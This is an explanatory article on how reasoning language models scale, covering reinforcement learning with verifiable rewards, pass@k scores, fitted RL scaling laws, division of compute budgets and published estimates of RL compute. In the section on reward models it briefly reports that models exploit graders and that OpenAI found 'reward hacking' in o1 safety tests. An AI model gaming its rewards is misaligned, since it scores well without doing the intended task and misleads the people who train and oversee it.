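# How reasoning models scale: reinforcement learning compute, reasoning tokens, parallel work and cost

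## What is a reasoning model, and in what ways can it be scaled up?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Given a competition maths problem, a conventional model starts on the answer at once, while a reasoning model first writes hundreds or thousands of words of intermediate steps, often with false starts and corrections. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines the term by this intermediate text alone and warns that "reasoning" does not imply that the model works through a problem as a person would. OpenAI presented o1, the model that made the idea popular, on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*.

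Scaling a model up means putting more of some resource into it, usually computation, in the hope of better results. Until o1, that mostly meant training larger models on more text. Training costs grew quickly, but the models stayed cheap to use. A ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a penny, according to *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 set of lecture slides by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. Reasoning models gave developers new ways to scale up.

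### From base model to reasoning model

Developers start with pre-training, in which they train a network to predict the next token (a word piece, about three-quarters of an English word on average) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model. Microsoft AI (2026) says the base model for MAI-Thinking-1 gained broad knowledge from pre-training and a follow-up stage heavy in science, maths and code. Those stages do not settle how the model should behave, how it should work through long tasks, or how much computation it should spend on a given problem.

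A base model will show some working if the prompt asks for it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to 2022, when Wei and colleagues found that prompting large models to write intermediate steps improved their performance on arithmetic and symbolic puzzles. This working is called the chain of thought, and the tokens in it are reasoning tokens. In the same few years, other groups sampled several chains and took the most common final answer, trained a second model to score candidate solutions, or fine-tuned a model on those of its own explanations that had led to correct answers.

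Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards combines these ideas into one training loop, and *ReSyn* (2026) describes one round. The training program draws a question, and the model writes a group of complete attempts, called rollouts. An automatic verifier compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the correct ones more likely and attempts like the incorrect ones less likely, and draws another question. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open example from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 16 rollouts per question, according to Brown. A task together with its tools and grader is called an environment, and all the computation used in this stage, including writing and grading rollouts, is called RL compute.

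The basic recipe does not grade the model's intermediate steps. Raschka reports that DeepSeek tried using them as a training signal, found that it did not help, and based the reward only on the final answer and its format. The model still learned to explain its steps, backtrack and correct itself, and Brown's slides show its accuracy and response length rising together during training. Training therefore produced the long chains without DeepSeek having to write them by hand. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that these chains were hard to read and mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek addressed these problems in the full R1 model with a longer recipe: training on a few thousand example chains in a conversational style, then RL, then fine-tuning on selected outputs and ordinary text, then a second round of RL that also covered helpfulness and harmlessness.

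Responses can also be scored by a learned reward model, a second network fitted to human preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, prefers a program that checks the answer, because it returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute, and because a model in training can find and exploit the gaps in a learned approximation. However, a program can only score tasks with checkable answers, which includes maths and code but mostly excludes open-ended helpfulness. Models can exploit programs too, and OpenAI mentions instances of "reward hacking" (scoring well without doing what the task intended) in its own safety tests of o1.

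Studies of reasoning models often report two scores, pass@1 and pass@k. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model that solves a problem one time in five will solve it at least once in 16 attempts about 97% of the time. Pass@k counts a success even if there was no way to tell which attempt was correct. In practice, one answer has to be selected, and the selection method affects accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's conventional model at the time, averaged 12%. Taking o1's most common answer among 64 attempts raised its score to 83%, and using a learned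 scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

### The two o1 charts, and how to read them

OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 included two scatter plots of the model's pass@1 on AIME problems against compute. The first plot used RL compute, so its dots showed the model's accuracy as training went on. The second used inference compute (many papers call it test-time compute), which is the computation a finished model uses to work on a problem. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line in both plots, showing that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more computation on each problem.

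OpenAI's plots had logarithmic horizontal axes with no numbers on them. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord works out that each axis spans a factor of almost exactly 100. On his reading, 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from roughly 20% to roughly 80%, while the line for RL compute was about half as steep.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiplications. The step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. A straight line on such a chart therefore means

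score = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. The usual word for this relation is log-linear. With Ord's figures for the right-hand plot, b is 30 points. One unit of compute gives 20%, ten units give 50% and a hundred give 80%. Of the 99 units added along the way, 90 went on the last 30 points. Doubling the compute adds about nine points wherever one starts, and the second doubling costs twice as much as the first.

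Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) criticizes log-x charts for making diminishing returns look like steady progress. The line also cannot stay straight forever, because no score can pass 100%. The full curve is an S, flat at the bottom, roughly straight in the middle and flat again near its ceiling, which may be well below 100%. The straight stretch is weak evidence about what the model is doing, because researchers got similar lines between about 20% and 80% by running ordinary language models hundreds or thousands of times per problem and keeping any correct solution.

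When two models are plotted on such a chart, a curve further to the left means that model reaches the same score with a constant factor less compute. A steeper curve means that each multiplication of compute raises the score more, and a higher plateau means the model solves problems the other never solves with any amount of compute. These comparisons require the curves to cover some of the same range of compute. When OpenAI showed o1's successor o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, the o3 points sat far above the o1 points and also far to their right. The high-compute version of o3 had used more than 1,000 times the compute of the smallest o1 setting, at about $3,000 a puzzle, and no o3 point could be compared with an o1 point at the same compute.

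### Four axes

The right-hand o1 chart shows all the compute used on a problem as one number. It helps to break that number down, because a developer can get more out of reasoning in four ways.

Reasoning can get longer, as measured by the number of reasoning tokens in one chain of thought on a fixed set of tasks. Users can often choose this length themselves. Raschka counts five or six effort settings on each size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. The set of tasks has to be fixed because reasoning also gets longer when the tasks get bigger. According to Brown's slides, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, a later model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and current systems work for days or weeks. Some of that growth comes from more thought per problem and some from bigger problems. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference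 scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) draws this distinction.

Reasoning can also get better without getting longer. This can be measured by the score at a fixed number of tokens, or by the number of tokens needed to reach a fixed score, which is called token efficiency. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a training run in which the model improved both by reasoning for longer and by using fewer tokens. Meta rewarded correct answers and penalized long reasoning. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by writing more, then began to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its solutions again and improved further.

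Another quantity that can be scaled is the total amount of reasoning, summed over every attempt and every agent (a copy of the model working with some independence) that contributes to a task. This total can grow while each chain of thought stays the same length. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) takes this approach to competitive programming, with a pipeline that generates several solutions, checks them, refines them and ranks them. Parallel work can be faster because separate attempts run at the same time, whereas each token in a chain of thought has to wait for the one before. Brown adds that the standard parallel methods use compute less efficiently. Total reasoning can also be measured across a whole deployment, as all the tokens a company's models write for all its users in a day. That total depends on how many chips the company has and how many tasks arrive,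 and it can rise tenfold without any single answer improving.

Finally, reasoning can get cheaper. The measure is the result per dollar, most usefully stated as the cost per task at a fixed score. Cost per task and price per token can move in opposite directions. In an informal test on five questions in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), the small reasoning model o3-mini wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. Each of its tokens cost 44% as much, so its output cost about 10% more overall.

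These measures overlap. A longer chain adds to the total, and a model that needs fewer tokens for the same score is usually cheaper too. They all measure results, whereas RL compute, like pre-training, is an input. RL compute can change more than one of these measures. In Ord's account of the first reasoning models, RL raised the score somewhat at the same number of tokens and also let the model make good use of chains about 30 times longer. An increase in "RL scaling" alone therefore doesn't show whether a model reasons better, longer, or both.

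There is no standard list of ways to scale up a reasoning model, and most published lists sort them by where the compute goes. Raschka lists two ways to improve a model, training and inference, while Ord lists RL compute and inference compute. Meta lists three (pre-training, RL and test-time reasoning). Briski, of the chip maker Nvidia, also lists three in *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI* (pre-training, post-training and test-time scaling). In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide inference alone into three regimes: extending one line of working, sampling many finished attempts and choosing among them, and searching over unfinished ones.

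### What one task costs

A simple identity ties the axes together:

cost per task = attempts × tokens per attempt × FLOP per token × dollars per FLOP

A FLOP, the unit of compute, is one arithmetic operation. Producing one token takes roughly two FLOP per active parameter, because each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token.

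According to Epoch AI's figures from February 2025, an Nvidia H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour, which would buy 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar at full use. Chips that serve language models run at perhaps 10% of full use, so a dollar bought about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Suppose a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters writes 20,000 tokens on a hard problem. At 200 billion FLOP per token, the attempt takes 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and costs about 1.1 cents. Sixteen attempts take 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and cost about 18 cents. Epoch AI estimated that an ordinary 500-token chatbot reply from a model of the same active size takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, so one attempt uses as much compute as 40 of these replies, and sixteen attempts use as much as 640.

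This calculation covers the cost of the chips, but not the margin included in the price to a customer. It also excludes processing the input, which is trivial for a typed question but not for a long document. Epoch AI estimated that a 10,000-token input would raise the energy used by a short reply from 0.3 to about 2.5 watt-hours. Finally, it leaves out the work of choosing among attempts. Hariri and colleagues point out that this work can grow with the square of the number of attempts, because some selection rules compare every attempt with every other.

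Three of the axes appear in the identity. Longer reasoning raises the tokens per attempt, more total reasoning raises the product of attempts and tokens, and cheaper reasoning lowers the whole product for a given score. Better reasoning at a fixed length does not appear, because the identity includes only what was spent, not the resulting score.

A token budget doesn't specify how the tokens are used, so equal budgets are not equivalent. Sixteen attempts of 20,000 tokens and one chain of 320,000 tokens both cost 18 cents. The single chain takes about sixteen times as long to finish if the separate attempts run side by side, and it can recover from an early mistake only by revising its own work. The sixteen attempts each start afresh, but something must then pick the right one. For this reason, Hariri and colleagues object to reporting a score against a "budget" without the procedure that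 used it.

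## How does performance grow with reinforcement learning compute?

The nearly straight line in OpenAI's chart of o1's training must flatten eventually, and a developer considering ten times more RL needs to know where. Researchers try to predict this by training at several scales and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the results.

Pre-training has well-tested scaling laws. As Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, they describe the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting the next token of unseen text. The loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by the same fraction. The early fits held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. RL has no scaling laws as well established as these. Its performance is usually measured by the share of problems solved, which can't exceed 100%, and research groups differ in their tasks, training methods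 and ways of counting compute.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to RL runs on a fixed model and a fixed set of problems:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)ᴮ)

R(C) is the pass rate after the run has used compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain. B controls how steep the curve is. If B is 1, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81 times as much compute, and if B is 2, it takes nine times as much.

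The table uses an invented run with R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). It compares the run's curve with a straight line through the curve's midpoint that has the same slope there, about 0.23 per tenfold increase in compute.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
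| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

The line's first value is below this run's starting score, and its last value is above the run's ceiling of 0.6. Between 3,000 and 30,000 GPU-hours, however, the line and the curve differ by only about one percentage point. A researcher with measurements only from that range could not tell which formula was right, even though the two forecasts for a million GPU-hours differ by 26 percentage points.

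Far beyond the midpoint, the remaining gap to the ceiling follows an approximate power law in compute: A − R(C) ≈ (A − R₀) × (Cmid/C)ᴮ. In the invented run, each further tenfold increase in compute removes about nine-tenths of the remaining gap, so the absolute gains soon become very small.

### How well shorter runs predicted longer ones

Khatri's team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 maths problems, with up to 12,288 reasoning tokens per attempt. The team held back 1,000 of these problems, chosen at random. Every 100 training steps, the model tried each held-back problem 16 times, and the average pass rate became one point on the curve.

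Most fits excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems. The score rises quickly and almost linearly during this period, and less stable training methods can stall or behave erratically. For the final recipe, including the early points made little difference to the fit.

Khatri and colleagues then fitted the curve to the first part of a run and compared the forecast with the rest. They extrapolated several 8-billion-parameter runs from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours, the longest run from 50,000 to 100,000, and a run of a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, from 16,000 to 45,000. In each case the later measurements fell close to the forecast. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015 either way, and they treat 0.02 as the margin of error.

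The sigmoid predicted the longest run's ceiling more accurately than a power law did. When fitted to the first half of the run, the power law implied a ceiling of 100% and the sigmoid implied 64.5%. The run levelled off near 65%.

These forecasts were easier than the increases in compute suggest. The fitted coefficients imply that the longest run had made about 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the forecast covered a rise of at most three percentage points. The other forecasts also began when the run was about 90% of the way to its ceiling. Such forecasts can help a developer tell whether a run has nearly finished improving, but they are weak evidence that anyone can predict the ceiling early in a run.

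The formula also assumes that training stays stable, so a sigmoid fitted to the stable part of a run would not predict a later collapse. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing share of attempts hit the length limit before finishing. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually broke down once 10–15% of attempts were cut off this way, and the score then fell without recovering.

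### Which choices raise the ceiling, and which only the speed

A better score at one compute level could come from a higher ceiling or from a faster climb to the same ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that it could also come from a change in how the score was measured. Khatri and colleagues tried to separate ceiling from speed by changing one part of the training method at a time.

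Their starting point resembled GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. It reinforces or discourages each attempt in a group according to its "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If the attempts in a group all succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round.

One of the largest improvements came from using 32-bit precision in the model's last layer, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The 32-bit precision reduced this mismatch.

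The loss function, which turns advantages into changes to the model's weights, also affected the ceiling. GRPO and a popular variant, DAPO, ignore a token in an update once its probability has moved too far. CISPO, a newer loss, keeps the token but limits its weight, and it reached a considerably higher ceiling than DAPO. Other changes, such as normalizing advantages differently, had little effect on the final score.

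The team combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed one component at a time and ran each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The differences between the ceilings were within the margin of error. Going back to DAPO's loss barely changed the ceiling but reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77, so performance rose more slowly. The same change had mattered much more to the weaker starting recipe, so whether a choice affects the ceiling or the speed depends on the rest of the recipe.

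The attempts used for training can lag behind the latest version of the model, and the paper is inconsistent about what the size of this lag affects. ScaleRL sends each update to the chips writing attempts as soon as it is ready, even if they are halfway through an answer, which keeps the chips busy and the training data recent. The abstract lists the allowed lag among the choices that mainly affect speed, but according to an appendix it also moves the ceiling. In the direct comparison, the ceilings were similar and the difference in speed was large.

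Changes to the size of the run had clearer effects on the ceiling, as these fitted values from Khatri and colleagues show:

| Run | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Length limit raised to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Batch size raised from 768 to 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

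Longer attempts and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but both runs took more than four times as much compute to reach their midpoints. A team that compared the settings in a short trial would therefore pick the shorter attempts and smaller batches, which have lower ceilings. The larger model's ceiling was ten points higher than the smaller model's, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

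### The straight-line law, and a test of both

Several papers from 2026 instead fit a log-linear law, which gives a straight line like the one in the o1 charts. Meta reported this pattern in Muse Spark's scores on its training tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also cites Tan and colleagues, who studied model size, data and compute together in mathematical reasoning, and Shen and colleagues, who related the returns from RL to pre-training.

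The log-linear law has no ceiling to estimate, which suits teams that stop training long before a plateau. It is also what the sigmoid looks like over a short stretch. At any point, the slope of the sigmoid against the natural logarithm of compute is

(A − R₀) × B × q × (1 − q),

where q is the share of the total gain already made. The slope is greatest at the halfway point and changes little nearby. By the time the run has made 90% of its gain, the slope has fallen to 36% of its maximum.

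Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested both laws on a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. One run trained on 48,000 maths problems, and another added 5,000 coding problems. The team fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps well and were often almost indistinguishable.

After step 200, the maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line than to the sigmoid. The run with added coding problems began to flatten, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. The sigmoid predicted that run better on two maths benchmarks (MATH500 and AIME), the planning benchmark ACPBench, and the average of all the benchmarks. The two runs used the same starting model and training method, so a modest change to the training problems was enough to change which law worked better.

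Forecast accuracy also depended on the subject tested. Forecasts for maths, the main subject of training, held up well when extended to almost twice the compute, as did forecasts of the average score. Forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable, and scores on single benchmarks varied more than the average.

The fitted ceilings were often highly uncertain. The maths-only run's ceiling on MATH500 was 100% only because the fitting procedure capped it there. For the run that included coding problems, the ceiling on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench was 48.5% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it measured compute in training steps. Cheng, Huang and colleagues warn against reading such values as long-run limits.

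The slopes describe the measured range better. On AIME 2024, scores rise by about 13 points per tenfold increase in compute in the maths-only run and 22 points in the other. Ord's reading of the o1 chart implies roughly 15 points. The models are very different, so the similarity may be a coincidence. A slope measured in the middle of the curve is also a poor guide to its end.

A more basic limitation of most RL scaling laws is that researchers test them on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. The ceiling in ScaleRL therefore applies to problems from that collection. Khatri and colleagues found that scores on AIME 2024 rose along with the held-out score. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the held-out score kept rising, so a curve fitted to the held-out score would not have revealed the plateau.

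The models are also much smaller than frontier models. ScaleRL's longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero, but on a model with 8 billion parameters rather than 671 billion. The tasks were mostly maths problems with a single checkable answer. Nobody has published a comparable test for a frontier model learning to do long jobs with tools, so applying these curves to such a model means extrapolating in model size, type of task and compute.

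### Why the curve has this shape

In RL, unlike in pre-training, the training data change as the model learns, because the model generates them itself. It is therefore a little surprising that such simple curves fit at all. Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer an explanation based on how a model chooses among strategies.

They assume that the model first picks a strategy, such as working through every case or simplifying the algebra, and then carries it out. They also assume that, after some early training, the model stops getting better at carrying out strategies. Its score then depends on p, the probability that it picks a strategy that works.

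RL learns from the contrast between successful and unsuccessful attempts. There is little contrast when p is near 0, because almost everything fails, or when p is near 1, because almost everything succeeds. This makes the learning signal proportional to p(1 − p). The same factor comes in a second time because the model turns internal scores into probabilities, and a given change in the scores moves a probability most when it is near one half. Together, these effects give

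rate of change of p ∝ [p(1 − p)]².

At p = 0.1 or p = 0.9, progress is about 13% as fast as at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01 or p = 0.99, it is less than 0.2% as fast. Improvement is therefore slow at first, faster in the middle and slow again near the top, which makes the curve S-shaped.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove that Khatri's sigmoid and the straight line both only approximate this S-curve over a limited range, with an error that shrinks with the square of the range's width. Their main text gives error bounds below 1% for ranges of up to 30 percentage points in p. But in an appendix example where p goes from 0.65 to 0.95, the bounds are 4.9% for the sigmoid and 1.75% for the line.

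The proof needs three strong assumptions: there is only one training problem, the model's skill at carrying out strategies is frozen, and training on that problem helps with every test problem. Real runs use tens of thousands of problems, some of which pull the model in different directions. The theory plausibly explains why two different formulas fit the same run, but it doesn't justify trusting either formula far outside the measured range.

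### Dividing a fixed budget

The scaling laws treat compute as a single quantity, but a team with a fixed budget still has to decide how to use it. Writing attempts is usually the largest cost, and the number of attempts is

total rollouts = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × updates.

With 32 problems per update, a budget of about a million rollouts allows either 512 updates with 64 rollouts per problem or 64 updates with 512 rollouts per problem. The second plan gives the model a more accurate signal at each update but far fewer chances to use what it has learned.

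*IsoCompute Playbook*, by Cheng, Xie and colleagues, compared many such plans on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It used a set of easy problems, which the model initially solved 30–60% of the time, and a set of hard ones, which it initially solved at most about 6% of the time. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget, because runs with few rollouts improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with more started slowly and kept improving. On the easy set, with 32 problems per batch, the best number stopped rising at about 512, and 2,048 rollouts did no better.

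On the easy set, extra rollouts mainly made the model more consistent, raising the share of problems it solved four times out of four. On the hard set, they mainly helped it solve more problems at least once. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, a group of 16 rollouts has a 15% chance of containing a success, and a group of 512 has a 99% chance.

The group size that gave the best average score was smaller on the hard set, although hard problems might seem to need larger groups. Cheng, Xie and colleagues explain that large groups use much of the budget on problems the model still can't solve. With smaller groups, the model can make more updates on problems it has begun to solve.

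Khatri and colleagues found that the number of rollouts per problem made little difference, but they tested only 8 to 32 with the total batch size fixed, and noted that larger batches might give a clearer result. Cheng, Xie and colleagues tested up to 2,048 rollouts per problem and found that the number of problems per batch mattered little as long as it was neither very small nor very large. When hardware limits the total batch size, they recommend many problems with few rollouts each for a small compute budget, and fewer problems with more rollouts each for a large one.

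A longer run also has to reuse its training problems. In the ScaleRL experiments, the first pass through the problem set took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so a 16,000-GPU-hour run made roughly ten passes, and the score on held-out problems was still improving slightly at the end. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found a limit to this repetition with smaller sets of easy problems, where the held-out score fell while the training score kept rising. The useful number of passes probably depends on the number of problems and how quickly the model masters them.

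The budget also has to cover updating the model and grading its attempts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) counted the FLOP for each part in small experiments on Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For a 3-billion-parameter model with automatic grading, the runs that scored best on their own training reward often used about 72% of their FLOP on updates.

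This seems to conflict with ScaleRL, where 64 of the 80 chips in a standard run wrote attempts and only 16 updated the model. Much of the difference comes from counting chips instead of FLOP. Ordinary training on a token takes about six FLOP per parameter, while writing it takes two, so a program that trains once on everything it writes will use 75% of its FLOP on updates. But chips do far less arithmetic per hour when they write text one token at a time, so writing can take most of the chip time while using a minority of the FLOP.

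Grading takes a noticeable share of the compute budget only when a second model reads the working. With a 7-billion-parameter grader, the best share for updates in Wilhelm and Kao's experiments fell to about 44%. This is close to a simple estimate that updates to the 3-billion-parameter model would take about 47% of the FLOP under ordinary training if the grader reads each token once. Wilhelm and Kao caution that the lower share doesn't mean a model needs less training when it has a better grader.

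The more expensive grading brought no clear benefit. Across five kinds of reward, the best accuracy on two maths benchmarks ranged from 69.8% to 71.4%. Each figure came from 500 problems, which gives a sampling error of about two points. The best division also depended on how success was measured. Final-answer accuracy was usually highest with the most updates, but a separate model rated the quality of the working highest with an intermediate number.

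Model size is the hardest part of the compute budget to settle by looking at RL alone. A larger model uses more compute per token, so the same budget allows fewer attempts and updates. Llama 4 Scout still outperformed a smaller model in the ScaleRL experiments, but the comparison counted only RL compute, not the extra compute that a larger model needs for pre-training and for generating each token after training.

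## How much reinforcement learning compute is being spent, and what limits it?

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for RL when training reasoning models, so outsiders estimate it from chip-hours, token counts and, occasionally, charts shown at a model's launch. These estimates suggest that RL used much less compute than pre-training in 2024, but a similar amount for at least a few models by 2026.

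### The first estimates

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it showed a chart in which the final version of o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1. Epoch AI argued in May 2025 that the chart almost certainly counted only RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% on AIME with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if that figure covered all of its training. Because the chart showed only relative compute, Epoch AI turned to models with more published detail.

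Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for the RL stage of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and Epoch AI assumed that the chips ran at 30% of that speed:

140,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

This is less than 1% of the compute that Meta used to pre-train the original base model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had a far smaller RL stage of 90 updates, each using 64 problems with eight attempts at each. If an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, the model generated about 460 million tokens and the stage used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute used for pre-training.

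Both models scored well on reasoning tests, but before RL, Nvidia had fine-tuned its model on chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft had used chains from o3-mini. The small amount of RL compute they used is therefore weak evidence of how much a developer would need to reach such scores without a stronger model to copy.

R1 is a better comparison for o1 because the two had similar scores. Epoch AI put R1's RL compute at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of the compute used to pre-train its base model, but this is probably too high. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, on chips that do arithmetic about as fast as an H100. At the speed and utilization that Epoch AI assumed for Nvidia's run, this comes to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The full R1 needed more RL, and 8-bit arithmetic can double a chip's speed, but together these would have to explain a roughly fivefold gap for Epoch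 AI's estimate to be right.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that raising RL spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to scale it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much compute as the largest training runs of the time used.

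### Did growth slow down as forecast?

Epoch AI forecast that RL compute could grow tenfold every few months only while it was small. At one tenfold increase every four months, it would take a year to grow from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year at the frontier, so the next tenfold increase would take about 20 months.

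RL compute seems to have caught up with pre-training compute at some companies. In July 2025, xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 showed about as much of one as of the other, though such a chart can only support a ratio, not an amount in FLOP. In an outside analysis, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that the major gains of the preceding months came from more RL compute. If they are right, much of OpenAI's growth in training compute during that period went into RL.

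The forecast that RL would catch up has some support, but its predicted slowdown to fourfold growth a year remains untested. Testing it would require RL compute figures for several successive models from one frontier developer, and the public figures stop at the ratio between o1 and o3.

### The Beam run

The most useful disclosure of 2026 comes from the American company Reflection AI, which released the weights of its model Beam in October. Beam has 501 billion parameters and activates 23.4 billion of them for each token. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives these figures for its two largest stages of training:

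| | Pre-training | Main RL run |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 chips | 6,144 | about 10,500 |
| Duration | under four weeks | four weeks |
| Amount of training | 23.8 trillion tokens | over 100 million rollouts |

The company believes this is one of the largest RL runs by any open lab. For comparison, the *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report* describes an earlier open model with 12 billion active parameters, whose RL training used up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips.

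Based on the disclosed figures, four weeks of RL on 10,500 chips took about 7.1 million GPU-hours. Pre-training took at most 4.1 million, so RL used at least 1.7 times as much chip time. It also used about 70 times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, on much faster chips.

Converting this into FLOP takes assumptions. At the usual six FLOP per active parameter per token, pre-training used 3.3 × 10²⁴ in total. RL takes about eight, because the model also writes the tokens:

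RL compute ≈ 10⁸ rollouts × tokens per rollout × 8 × 23.4 × 10⁹

The answer depends mostly on the length of an average rollout, which has to be guessed:

| Assumed tokens per rollout | RL compute (FLOP) | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.9 × 10²³ | 6% |
| 30,000 | 5.6 × 10²³ | 17% |
| 100,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 56% |

The middle row is a reasonable guess. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, so 30,000 tokens would mean about 40 tokens a second, including time spent waiting for tools. But a minority of rollouts ran for hours, which makes the average longer than the median. The formula also leaves out the text the model read from its tools, the rollouts the company threw away, and the models used as judges. All of these push the true figure up.

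Chip time provides a check on the middle estimate. If the RL chips had done as much useful arithmetic per hour as the pre-training chips, the RL run would have used about 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The middle estimate implies that they did a tenth as much per hour, which is plausible because generating text uses chips inefficiently and some chips may have sat idle while tools ran.

Beam's RL therefore took more chip time than its pre-training but probably fewer FLOP, so whether RL has "caught up" depends on the unit. Chip time is closer to what a developer pays for. Beam is also evidence about Epoch AI's forecast only within one company's budget, because its pre-training was about 30 times smaller than the frontier runs the forecast covered.

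Reflection AI says that Beam's scores kept rising with RL compute and showed no sign of a plateau. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the pass rate rose from 35% at 79% of the way through the run to 41% at the end. But the company changed its mix of training tasks five times and added a harder set of software tasks between those two measurements, so the rise doesn't show that a run on a fixed set of tasks would avoid the ceilings found in fitted RL curves. This much RL also didn't put Beam ahead of other open models. According to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, Beam scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90.6.

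### Finding enough good tasks

A developer with more chips also needs more problems for the model to practise on. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that suitable problems might run out. Beam's developers collected several million candidate tasks and kept nearly one million. During the training run, the model attempted each task about 100 times on average.

Most of the filtering was for quality and difficulty. The model learns only from tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so the set of useful tasks changes as it improves. Problems that were hard at the start of a run can be too easy to teach the model anything by the middle, and training on them then wastes compute.

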